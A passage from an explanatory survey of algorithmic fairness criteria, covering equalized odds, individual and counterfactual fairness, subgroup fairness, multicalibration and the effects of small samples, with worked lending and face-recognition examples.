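However, base rate tracking also conflicts with equalized odds. Let x be the average score of a group's negatives and y the average score of its positives. For a group with base rate p:

average score − p = (1 − p)x + py − p = x − p(x + 1 − y)

Equalized odds makes x and y the same in both groups, so the two sides can be equal only if p_A(x + 1 − y) = p_B(x + 1 − y). This requires either equal base rates or x + 1 − y = 0, which means every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1. This result extends the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues to a weaker criterion.

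Stewart and colleagues state the same result for a version that divides each average score by the base rate instead of subtracting it, but this version has an exception. Suppose that in each group, a lender gives a score of 1 to 40% of the people who would repay and 0 to everyone else. The ratio is 0.4 in both groups and the error rates are equal, even if base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect. The exception matters little in practice, because it requires a lender that never approves anyone who would default.

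Nielsen and Stewart weaken calibration differently, with a criterion called spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the group's lowest and highest scores. A group in which 25% of people reoffend would violate this criterion if everyone in it scored above 0.25. Spanning and equalized odds can both hold. For example, suppose one person in three is positive in one group and two in three in the other. If every positive in both groups scores 2/3 and every negative scores 1/3, the groups have the same error rates, and each base rate lies within its group's range of scores.

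Spanning is compatible with equalized odds, but it rules out very little. A designer can satisfy it by giving one person in each group a 0 and another a 1. Nielsen and Stewart reply that haphazard scores would tend to violate equalized odds, and that guaranteeing both criteria this way would require knowing the outcomes. In large groups, though, giving everyone a random score between 0 and 1 comes close to satisfying both, because positives and negatives average about 0.5 in every group and the scores span almost the whole range. Nielsen and Stewart do not claim that spanning is enough for fairness, even combined with equalized odds.

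### Error rates as evidence and as burdens

A statistical criterion can be useful even if fairness does not require it. If fairness required equal error rates, any violation would prove a system unfair. Unequal error rates may instead be only evidence, which makes unfairness more likely and which other facts can strengthen or weaken. Hedden accepts that violations may be evidence, and Fleisher argues that providing such evidence is the main value of all the criteria. A detective similarly treats fingerprints on a murder weapon as evidence, even though an innocent person may have left them and a murderer may have worn gloves.

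How strongly a statistical disparity suggests unfairness depends on what a fair system would be expected to produce. Suppose people use a credit score to judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair score should be equally informative for everyone, so a lack of calibration would be worrying. If base rates differ between groups, even a fair score would be expected to produce unequal false positive rates, so they would be weak evidence of unfairness.

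Pretrial detention is different because people who would not have reoffended lose their freedom when a court makes a mistake. Fleisher argues that a fair justice system would impose this burden about equally on Black and White defendants. On this view, COMPAS's unequal false positive rates are stronger evidence of unfairness than its calibration is of fairness.

Infra-marginality seems to undermine this, since calibrated scores could produce the same gap even when people at equal risk are treated equally. But a gap that is weak evidence about the algorithm can still be strong evidence about the system around it. Fleisher attributes the different rearrest rates of Black and White defendants to unjust social conditions, probably including unequal economic opportunities and biased arrests. A court that detains people based on those rates can add to the injustice even if it assesses every risk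 correctly.

Under the argument from burdens, the gap matters even if it is not evidence of something else. Detention protects the public, but some people lose their freedom by mistake. Among people who would not have reoffended, those who are Black are nearly twice as likely to be rated high risk. They can reasonably object to this even though the score is equally informative for judges.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman similarly separates what a score gives people reason to believe from what they ought to do. Hellman treats unequal ratios of false positive to false negative rates as a possible sign of unfairness, because they may mean that a system weighs the two kinds of mistake differently for different groups. For COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for White defendants. The difference calls for an explanation but does not prove that anyone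 weighed the mistakes differently, because the coin predictor has ratios of 3 and 1 even with a single threshold.

Making the rates equal does not always solve the problem. A developer could equalize false positive rates by raising White defendants' scores, which would jail more White defendants without helping any Black defendant. Fleisher compares this to managing the news, because it removes the evidence of a problem but not the problem. If biased arrests cause the gap, a court needs better data and the police need to change how they make arrests. If the data are sound but the burden is still unacceptable, the court could use different thresholds for different groups or detain fewer people.

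## Fairness to individuals: similar treatment and causal tests

Group criteria compare averages, so a lender can satisfy one and still treat a particular applicant badly. An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know whether a similar applicant got one, or whether the lender would have approved the loan if the person refused had belonged to another group. Computer scientists have turned both questions into criteria. An older and simpler rule hides the applicant's group from the lender.

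### Deleting the protected attribute

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines fairness through unawareness as the rule that a system must not explicitly use any protected attribute. An engineer can follow this rule by deleting a column, but it fails because other columns often carry the same information. In the earlier example of the bank that scored applicants by zip code, guessing an applicant's group from the address would be right 80% of the time. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) cites a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own answer from the data would not have hidden it.

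Deleting the attribute can even make a fair model unfair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that knows which customers drive red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group, group B, also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's preference for red is scored as one point for being aggressive plus one point for belonging to group B. Half of each group is aggressive, and an aggressive driver costs the insurer $1,000 a year while a calm one costs nothing.

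| Driver | Liking for red | True cost | Premium without group | Premium with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, calm | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Group A, aggressive | 1 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Group B, calm | 1 | $0 | $500 | $0 |
| Group B, aggressive | 2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Without the group column, the insurer can't tell an aggressive driver in group A from a calm one in group B, so it charges both $500. The average premium is then $250 in group A and $750 in group B, although the groups cost the insurer the same. With the column, the insurer can subtract the point that comes from group membership and charge everyone correctly. Kusner and colleagues prove that linear regression makes this correction automatically in such cases. It doesn't make the correction if group membership also affects the outcome, for example because of discrimination.

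Ferrara proposes a stricter test of equal treatment. An auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict each person's group from these contributions. If the second model beats chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if selection rates are equal. This can happen when a model favors a group on one feature and penalizes it on another. The test is hard to pass when groups differ in relevant ways. If a lender looked only at income, and 75% of group A and 30% of group B had high incomes, the second model could be right 72.5% of the time.

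### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork and colleagues proposed a rule called individual fairness, which limits how differently a system may treat people who are similar for the purpose at hand. It requires a distance d(x, y) between any two people, from 0 if they are the same in every relevant way to 1 if they are very different. A strict cutoff would usually break such a limit, so the rule applies to probabilities. If M(x) is person x's chance of getting a loan, then for every pair of people:

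|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Suppose three loan applicants have repayment chances of 80%, 60% and 30%. The lender gains $1,000 if a loan is repaid and loses $1,000 if the borrower defaults. The distance between two applicants is the difference in their chances of repaying. The table shows each applicant's chance of getting a loan under the lender's most profitable rule, with no fairness requirement and with two versions of the distance.

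| Chance of repaying | No requirement | Distance = difference | Distance = twice the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 30% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Expected profit | $800 | $560 | $720 |

Without a fairness requirement, the lender treats the last two applicants completely differently although they are only 0.3 apart. Individual fairness narrows the gap, partly by giving a 50% chance of a loan to someone who will probably default. Doubling the distances removes that chance and makes the middle applicant worse off. The scale of the distances therefore matters as much as the ranking of applicants, and no statistic in the lender's records determines that scale.

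The rule limits differences in treatment but never requires them, so a lender that refused everyone would satisfy it. It also allows companies with different aims to share one measure, such as two advertisers, one looking for customers with good credit and the other for customers with poor credit. Dwork and colleagues, who give this example, also point out that differential privacy has the same mathematical form, with databases in place of people.

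### When individual fairness produces demographic parity

Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap in selection rates that individual fairness allows between two groups is their Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would make the groups match. In the original lending example, if the distance between applicants is the difference in their scores, the Wasserstein distance is 0.30. A lender that made each applicant's chance of a loan equal to their score would reach this limit, with selection rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The original lender has a gap of only 18 percentage points, but it violates individual fairness by lending to everyone who scores 0.4 and no one who scores 0.2.

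If the Wasserstein distance is zero, every individually fair rule satisfies demographic parity. If the distance is large, a lender can satisfy both criteria by treating everyone the same, but may have few other options. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with loan advertisements. In their example, 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority. Under the distance measure, people form two clusters, one with low credit scores and one with high scores, and those in the same cluster count as practically identical. The low cluster contains 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority.

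Let p be the chance that a person in the low cluster sees an advertisement for a good loan, and q the chance for a person in the high cluster. The average chance is 0.9p + 0.1q for the minority and 0.1p + 0.9q for the majority. These are equal only if p = q, so demographic parity requires the advertiser to ignore credit scores.

Giving up parity is risky too. An advertiser who disliked the minority could show everyone in the low cluster an insulting message. This would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, while treating similar people identically.

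As a compromise, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring parity between groups and strictly applying the similarity rule only within each group. Another option is to change the distance measure so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. The justification is that people with fewer resources may have potential that their records don't show.

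### Who decides which people are similar

Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the distance measure is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it. Credit scores already serve as a rough version. *Fairness in Learning* (2016) notes that the proposal assumes the designer knows the right measure, and instead compares options by their expected reward. The designer must then choose the right reward. If it is measured by future cost, for example, two patients could count as similar even if one is much sicker.

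Fleisher raises four objections to individual fairness in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021):

- A system can treat similar people alike and still be unfair, as the advertiser with the insulting message does.
- The people who judge similarity may have the same biases that the rule is supposed to prevent.
- Someone has to decide which characteristics are morally relevant before measuring distance, so the rule presupposes moral judgments that a definition of fairness should help people make.
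- Some values have no common scale. A university, for example, might have to say how many exam points a given amount of hardship is worth.

Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one useful tool among several but cannot define fairness. Publishing the measure, as Dwork and colleagues propose, helps most with the second and third objections, because applicants can then see the judgments behind it and challenge them.

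Binns, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020), argues that the two kinds of fairness conflict only when people apply the measures without asking what caused an inequality. In the lending example, an applicant who scores 0.4 in group B ranks about as high in that group as some applicants who score 0.8 do in group A. Someone who blames the gap in scores on wage discrimination could count these applicants as similar, and a distance that matches people by rank leads to demographic parity. Someone who thinks the scores reflect fair differences would consider the applicants 0.4 apart and see no reason to want parity. Both positions are consistent because they rest on different views of what caused the gap.

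Treating similar individuals alike can conflict with equalizing scores across groups once a designer has fixed a distance measure that ignores group membership. Benítez-Peña and colleagues explain that if a model's scores differ by group, an engineer can equalize their distributions afterward only by adjusting the scores differently for each group. Two people from different groups with the same features and the same original score can then get different results.

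Their review lists 16 works that address both kinds of fairness. It reports that improving group fairness can worsen individual fairness in practice, but that tuning a model often reveals settings that improve both. The evidence is narrow, since 13 of the 16 works use at least one of the same three datasets: census incomes, German credit records and COMPAS. Only 56% of the methods come with public code.

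### Counterfactual fairness

Individual fairness compares two real people. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, compares a person with the same person in an imagined world where they belong to another group. Let D(a′) be the decision someone would get if their group were a′. For a person with features x in group a, the criterion requires:

P(D(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

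To calculate D(a′), an analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes. Suppose annual income in group B is $30,000 + U, and discrimination by employers raises it by $10,000 in group A. U stands for everything else that affects income, such as training and luck. For an applicant in group B who earns $38,000, the calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the background variable from the data: U = $8,000.
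2. Change the applicant's group to A.
3. Recalculate everything that group membership affects: income becomes $48,000.

An income requirement of $45,000 violates counterfactual fairness because the lender refuses this applicant but would have approved the same person in group A. If the lender instead requires U to be at least $5,000, it approves the applicant in either group. It then refuses someone in group A who earns $42,000, more than this applicant, because that person's U is only $2,000.

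The third step is easy to get wrong. As *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) explains, the change has to carry through to all the variables that the protected attribute affects, directly or indirectly. But Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a counterfactual person as identical in every feature except the protected attribute. The lender with the $45,000 cutoff would pass that test, because the applicant's income would stay at $38,000. Any model that ignores the group column would also pass, so the test is no stronger than fairness through unawareness.

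*Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) uses the name "counterfactual fairness" for an intermediate version. In its hiring example, changing an applicant's gender can change their first name but not their education, because education directly affects job performance. The test is reasonable, but it permits effects that the original definition forbids.

Even a perfect predictor can violate counterfactual fairness. If employers' prejudice leads some members of group B to default on loans, a lender that foresaw every default would satisfy equalized odds but not counterfactual fairness, because group membership is a cause of default. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, asks whether ignoring such a risk helps the applicant, since a business owner whom customers avoid out of prejudice could end up in debt. Silva suggests sharing the cost of failure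 through government or charity funds, or tax incentives for banks.

Another worry is that counterfactual fairness ignores obstacles a person has overcome. Silva discusses an objection from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who argue that a counterfactually fair model would treat an exceptional law school applicant as average if a disability had halved the applicant's study time. Silva replies that if two applicants have the same grades, the one with the disability would have had better grades without it. A model that considers each applicant's grades both with and without the disability would therefore rank that applicant at least as high as the other.

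### Building a counterfactually fair model

The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) warns that this may require removing most or all features. The alternative is to estimate background variables such as U and use those.

Kusner and colleagues tried this with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from college grades and entrance exam scores. They believed race and sex affected all of these, so they could not use any of the scores directly. One of their models estimated a hidden variable, "knowledge", that influences every score. Another predicted each score from race and sex and kept only the difference between the student's actual score and the predicted one.

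The typical prediction error was 0.929 for the knowledge model and 0.918 for the remainder model, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. The two fair models' errors were about 5% to 6% higher than that of the most accurate model. When the researchers simulated students with a different race, the predictions of the two unfair models changed. Changing a student's sex made little difference, because sex had little effect on the scores in the causal model. The simulations assumed that the researchers' causal model was correct, so they can't be used to test it.

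### Direct, proxy and permitted paths

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of group membership, but some people would accept certain effects. A causal diagram, which has arrows from causes to effects, can help them specify which. In a simple lending diagram, group membership affects the decision along three paths:

| Path | How it works | Possible judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Group → decision | the lender scores the groups differently | forbidden, as direct discrimination |
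| Group → neighborhood → decision | segregation affects where people live, and the lender scores addresses | forbidden, as a proxy |
| Group → income → decision | employers pay the groups differently, and the lender considers income | permitted, because borrowers repay out of income |

Path-specific fairness requires the decision to stay the same when a person's group changes only along the forbidden paths. Suppose a lender gives one point for every $1,000 of income and 10 points for living in the north of the city, and requires 45 points for a loan. The earlier applicant from group B earns $38,000 and lives in the south. According to the causal model, the same person in group A would earn $48,000 and live in the north.

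| What changes | Income points | Neighborhood points | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 | 0 | 38 | refused |
| The neighborhood path only | 38 | 10 | 48 | loan |
| Every path | 48 | 10 | 58 | loan |

This lender violates both criteria. If it stopped giving points for neighborhoods, changing the neighborhood path would have no effect, so the lender would satisfy path-specific fairness. It would still violate counterfactual fairness, because the applicant would have earned enough in group A.

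Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give the general condition:

E[D(Π, a′) | W] = E[D | W]

Π is the set of forbidden paths, D(Π, a′) is the decision after changing the group to a′ along those paths only, and W is the information used to decide which people to compare. In their example, a college might allow race to affect admission through applicants' preparation, but not through their access to test coaching.

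The diagram does not determine which paths are fair. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted women at a lower rate than men. In a common account, this was because women applied to more competitive courses. Kusner and colleagues would accept this path if applicants controlled their choice of course. Someone who thought schools had steered girls toward those courses might consider it unfair.

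### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

In the remainder model from the law school study, the remainders have the same average for every race and sex, which resembles demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are almost equivalent.

They first argue that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Counterfactually fair predictions depend on background variables, which they assume are independent of group membership, so the predictions are also independent of group membership. Silva agrees that this holds in the simplest causal diagrams, but it can fail if the model uses something that came before group membership. Suppose religion is the protected attribute and birthplace influences religion. Changing someone's religion would not change where they were born, so a lender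 can use birthplace and still satisfy counterfactual fairness. The lender's selection rates could then differ by religion.

Rosenblatt and Witter also argue the converse, that a trivial modification makes any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. They treat the prediction itself as the background variable, and acknowledge that they are choosing the causal model themselves. Silva objects that a background variable must stand for real causes, not just be a mathematical construct.

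Silva's counterexample is a predictor that measures how many standard deviations someone's score X is above their own group's average:

prediction = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

Here μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of scores in the person's group. If scores follow a normal distribution in each group, the predictions have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. Counterfactual fairness also requires that each person would have the same relative position in the other group. If the correlation between people's actual scores and the scores they would have had in the other group is 0.5, someone one standard deviation above the mean in group B would be expected to score only half a standard deviation above the mean in group A. No experiment can measure this correlation, because nobody takes the same test as a member of both groups.

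The equivalence therefore depends on strong causal assumptions, for example that everyone would keep their rank if their group changed. This assumption holds in some simple models, including the remainder model in the law school study. In those models, a lender can satisfy both criteria by ranking people within their own groups. Rosenblatt and Witter found that two simple adjustments of this kind outperformed three existing counterfactual methods on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva disputes the comparison, partly because Rosenblatt and Witter replaced one of the three methods with fairness through unawareness.

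### Policies that everyone could improve on

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that when a college adopts a causal criterion, it could almost always have chosen another policy that everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would prefer, whatever weight they give to each. Here "almost always" means that exceptions exist but are as unlikely as picking one exact number at random from a continuous range.

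Under one prominent definition, the college has to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications or group. For example, suppose there are two groups, test scores are either high or low, and every applicant might have had either score in the other group. Counterfactual fairness then requires the admission chance for each combination of score and group to equal a weighted average of the two chances in the other group. The highest chance can equal such an average only if both chances in the other group are just as high. Those two chances are then also the highest, so by the same reasoning all four must be equal.

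A college can easily improve on such a lottery. Suppose there are 100 places and 100 applicants from each group, and 60 applicants in group A and 40 in group B have high scores. A lottery would admit about 50 people from each group, including about 50 high scorers in total. By taking high scorers first within each group, the college could admit 49 people from group A and 51 from group B, including 89 high scorers. It would have better-prepared students and slightly more from group B than under the lottery.

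In this small case, the lottery results from uncertainty about the score each applicant would have had. The lender in the income example could calculate exactly what an applicant would have earned in the other group, so it could satisfy counterfactual fairness and still distinguish between applicants.

The theorem also doesn't account for concerns about how a college decides, as well as whom it admits. Someone who believes that race should never affect admission might prefer the constrained policy even if it reduced both preparation and diversity. But for a college that mainly wants a well-prepared and diverse class, the theorem is a strong reason to pursue those goals directly.

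### Can race or sex change on its own?

Causal criteria that compare a person across groups assume that it makes sense to change someone's group and recalculate the rest of their life. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question this assumption in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) by comparing sex to religious status. A religion's beliefs and practices are part of what belonging to it means, rather than effects of belonging. They argue that the supposed effects of sex are similarly part of what sex is in society. A diagram with an arrow from sex to choice of department implies that someone could remove the arrow without changing what sex means, which they doubt.

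The same objection applies to the lending example. If lower pay and segregated housing are part of what it means to belong to group B, then the question of what this person would have earned in group A may have no clear answer. Path-specific fairness has the same problem, because it changes some of these factors while holding others fixed.

Kusner and colleagues regard a change of race in a causal model as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Silva similarly rejects the argument that because race has many aspects, none of them can be a cause. Experiments can isolate some of these aspects. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention studies that change the name on a job application, which changes the race an employer perceives but not the applicant's qualifications.

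Such experiments provide good evidence of direct discrimination, but they can't show what an applicant would have earned if they had grown up in another group. A lender may need to know this to apply counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally cannot confirm the equations behind counterfactual claims, and they describe causal models as provisional. They point to methods that enforce approximate fairness under several competing models at once.

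The lender could at least check how much its decisions depend on the assumed $10,000 pay gap. If the gap were $5,000, an applicant in group A who earns $42,000 would have a U of $7,000, which is above the $5,000 cutoff, and would get a loan. If the gap were $15,000, the same applicant's U would be −$3,000 and the lender would refuse the loan.

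## Many groups, small samples and unreliable measurements

The lending example compares two groups of 1,000 applicants each. Real applicants differ in sex, age, ethnicity and disability at once, and a lender may have records on only a few people with a particular combination.

### Fair by sex and by ethnicity, unfair to one combination

An earlier example had 1,000 people, of whom 500 were women and 200 belonged to group B, but only 10 were women in group B. Suppose all of them apply for loans, with these results:

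| Loans granted | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 150 of 310 (48%) | 250 of 490 (51%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Group B | 100 of 190 (53%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Total | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The lender has perfect demographic parity by sex and by group, yet it refused every woman in group B. Approval rates for the other three combinations of sex and group are within three points of 50%, so the totals look normal.

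A model can pass fairness tests on race and sex separately but fail on combinations of the two. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party, although it can arise without anyone intending it. In their example, a system approves Black men and White women and rejects everyone else. If all four combinations are equally common, each race and each sex has a 50% approval rate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which models trained with common fairness methods often passed tests on single attributes but failed on combinations.

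### Gender Shades and later face tests

The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. The programs mislabeled up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

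Older test sets would have mostly hidden the problem. In IJB-A, a US government set, only 4.4% of people were darker-skinned women, so an error rate of 34.7% for them would add 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. In the new set they made up 21.3%, enough to add 7.4 points.

The worst-served group is not always the same. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures that Wu and Bowyer published in 2023 for five face-recognition algorithms, which were tested on recognizing people rather than labeling their gender. All five did worst on Asian women. The weakest algorithm recognized 65% of them and the strongest 90%. The strongest recognized Black women and Black men about equally often (98.0% and 97.7%). An auditor who checked only the group that fared worst in 2018 would have missed the lower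 accuracy for Asian women.

### Subgroup fairness

Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes already give 1,024 full combinations. An auditor also cannot demand equality for every possible set of people because, as with calibration, only a perfect system could achieve it.

Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the test to groups that a certain type of rule can define, such as all combinations of protected attributes. For every such group g, subgroup fairness requires:

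(share of people in g) × |selection rate in g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

A similar formula covers false positive rates. The first factor is there because nobody can reliably estimate rates for tiny groups, but it also gives them little protection. For the women in group B above, the left side is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so if γ is 0.01, the lender passes even though it refused all ten of them. The system that approves only Black men and White women scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and fails.

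An auditor can search for mistreated groups without listing them all by training a model to predict the decisions from protected attributes alone. If some group has an unusual selection rate, knowing who belongs to it helps predict who gets a loan. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is essentially as hard as this prediction problem. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can always solve it, although ordinary learning methods often work in practice.

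They also used the search to train fair models. A "learner" trains a model, an "auditor" finds the group with the largest violation, and the learner trains again with a penalty for that violation. They tried this on data about 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime, with 18 protected attributes that mostly described racial makeup. The resulting models ranged from a 12% error rate with a largest violation of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with no violation. Always guessing "low crime" would be wrong about 30% of the time. These results are for the communities used in training, so the models could do worse on new ones.

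### Multicalibration

Subgroup fairness limits differences in how often groups are selected or wrongly selected. Multicalibration instead requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) define it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*.

The algorithm starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5. It then takes each group on the list, looks at the members who share a score, and compares that score with their actual repayment rate. If the two differ by more than the permitted error, the algorithm shifts those people's scores by the difference. It repeats this until every check passes.

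Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 men and 100 women. Only 20% of the women in group B would repay, compared with 60% of the men in group B and 60% of both men and women in group A. The list contains only four groups: A, B, men and women.

| Check | Share who repay | Men, A | Women, A | Men, B | Women, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group A, score 0.5 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
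| Group B, score 0.5 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Men, score 0.4 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Women, score 0.4 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The correction in the third row makes the scores of men in group B worse, and the one in the fourth row repairs them. The process still has to end, because each correction reduces the total squared error between the scores and the true probabilities.

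Here the algorithm found the right score for women in group B although that combination was not on the list, but this doesn't always happen. If only men in group A and women in group B would repay, all four listed groups would have a 50% repayment rate, and the algorithm would stop immediately with everyone at 0.5. A designer who wants to protect a combination should list it, but the running time grows in proportion to the length of the list.

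Hu raised the problem that one score can mean different things for the different groups a person belongs to. Multicalibration reduces this problem, but only for groups on the list, and it does not equalize error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders such as Tay-Sachs disease, which is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering Ashkenazi customers' scores to equalize errors would mislead them about their health. Under multicalibration, the group's average predicted risk stays higher, but the company must distinguish between customers within the group when the data allow.

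Multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that when an existing model is corrected, any increase in its squared error is less than six times the permitted calibration error, and that large corrections make it more accurate. They acknowledge that multicalibration does not address unfair data. For example, if a lender recorded late payments as defaults, its scores could be multicalibrated for the wrong label.

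Multicalibration can require much more data than calibrating scores for the population as a whole. If ε is the permitted calibration error, calibration for the whole population takes about 1/ε² records, since a lender could give everyone the average outcome as their score. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ records if the list of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. For the same reduction, the 2017 algorithm's guarantee required 10 million times as much. If the list of groups is fixed, about 1/ε² records are enough, but the simple method that achieves this makes a separate estimate for every combination of groups, and ten overlapping groups can form 1,024 combinations.

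### How small samples mislead

Even a test of one group can fail if the group is small. When an auditor estimates a rate p from n people, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the lender received only 50 applications from group B and approved 16, the same 32% as before. The margin is 13 points, so the lender's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 45%. That range includes 40%, the rate needed to pass the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 applicants, the range is 29% to 35%, and the auditor can conclude the lender falls short. About 130 applicants would reduce the margin to 8 points, but because samples vary, the auditor would still miss a lender with a true rate of 32% about half the time.

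Other rates are less certain because they use only some of the applicants:

| Rate in group B | Margin with 50 applicants | Margin with 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, 32% | 12.9 points (50 people) | 2.9 points (1,000 people) |
| False positive rate, 20% | 12.4 points (40 people) | 2.8 points (800 people) |
| True positive rate, 80% | 24.8 points (10 people) | 5.5 points (200 people) |
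| Positive predictive value, 50% | 24.5 points (16 people) | 5.5 points (320 people) |

The formula is only approximate for ten people, since its upper limit, 80% plus 24.8 points, is more than 100%. Adding noise to the data for privacy would widen the margins further.

Small samples also make fair systems look biased. Suppose a lender approves 32% of applicants from every group in the long run. If it compares two groups of 50, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 7 percentage points between them. With 1,000 people in each group, the average gap is under 2 points. With ten groups of 50, the highest and lowest rates will typically be about 20 points apart. If an auditor tests 1,024 combinations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fair lender will fail about 51 of them on average.

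### When measures rank systems differently

More data would not settle every disagreement, because two measures can rank the same systems differently even when everyone knows the exact error rates. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared the gap between men and women for the five face-recognition algorithms, within each of four racial groups. They measured it as a difference in error rates, as a ratio of error rates, and as the number of people a tester would need in order to detect the gap. On this last measure, a larger number means less bias. Three of the algorithms illustrate the problem for White faces:

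| Algorithm | Women recognized | Men recognized | Difference | Error ratio | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 86.2% | 9.6 points | 1.69 | 279 |
| 4 | 92.7% | 95.8% | 3.1 points | 1.74 | 946 |
| 5 | 95.8% | 98.8% | 3.0 points | 3.46 | 462 |

Algorithm 1 is the most biased of the five by difference and the least biased by ratio. Algorithm 5 is the reverse, and algorithm 4 is the least biased on the third measure. Differences and ratios ranked the algorithms differently in all four racial groups, and gave conflicting results about which algorithm was more biased in 17 of the 40 within-group pairs.

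Ratios of error rates become unstable as algorithms improve. Error rates of 0.1% and 0.01% have a ratio of 10, though few people would experience either error. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer their third measure partly because it avoids this instability. But it uses the error rates without adjusting them, so it doesn't correct for the sampling problems above.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) also reports widespread disagreement, but the evidence is weak. Alsayed sorted people in a face dataset into four groups by the first letter of their names, then compared accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates using an index on which 0 means full agreement. Two face-recognition models scored between 0.99 and 1.14. Yet in the reported group results, all three measures rank the groups in the same order. The index appears to count high accuracy and low error as a disagreement.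 Its formula gives about 0.9 for those results, but 0.02 if overall error replaces accuracy.

### More than two outcomes

Many decisions have more than two possible results. A lender might offer a large loan, a small loan or none. Analysts often simplify such cases by comparing one result with all the others combined.

Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, tested this shortcut on two datasets. One contained census records, which they divided into three classes by income and education. The other contained students who had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated. They trained random forests to predict the class, and compared yes-or-no measures with a measure that reports the largest gap for any class. For the census data, the gaps between men and women in how often the model predicted each class were:

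| Class compared with the other two | Gap |
|---|---|
| Low income, low education | 4.9 points |
| Low income, high education | 32.3 points |
| High income | 27.4 points |

An auditor who tested only the first class would report a 5-point gap and miss a 32-point gap. The errors were sometimes larger for the students, whom the researchers grouped by gender and international status. Training a separate yes-or-no model for dropping out reduced the measured gap in predictive value from 63 points to 23. For students still enrolled, the same method overstated the gap in accuracy as 40 points instead of 24.

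The shortcut is less misleading if the auditor checks every class. In the census table, the three-class measure equals the largest of the three gaps. For the students, the three-class figure for predictive value was 63 points, while the largest yes-or-no gap from the same model was 53. The figures differ because Grazioso and colleagues split the data into ten parts, took the gap for the worst class in each part and averaged those gaps. Picking the worst of several noisy gaps inflates the result, just as it does when an auditor compares ten small groups.

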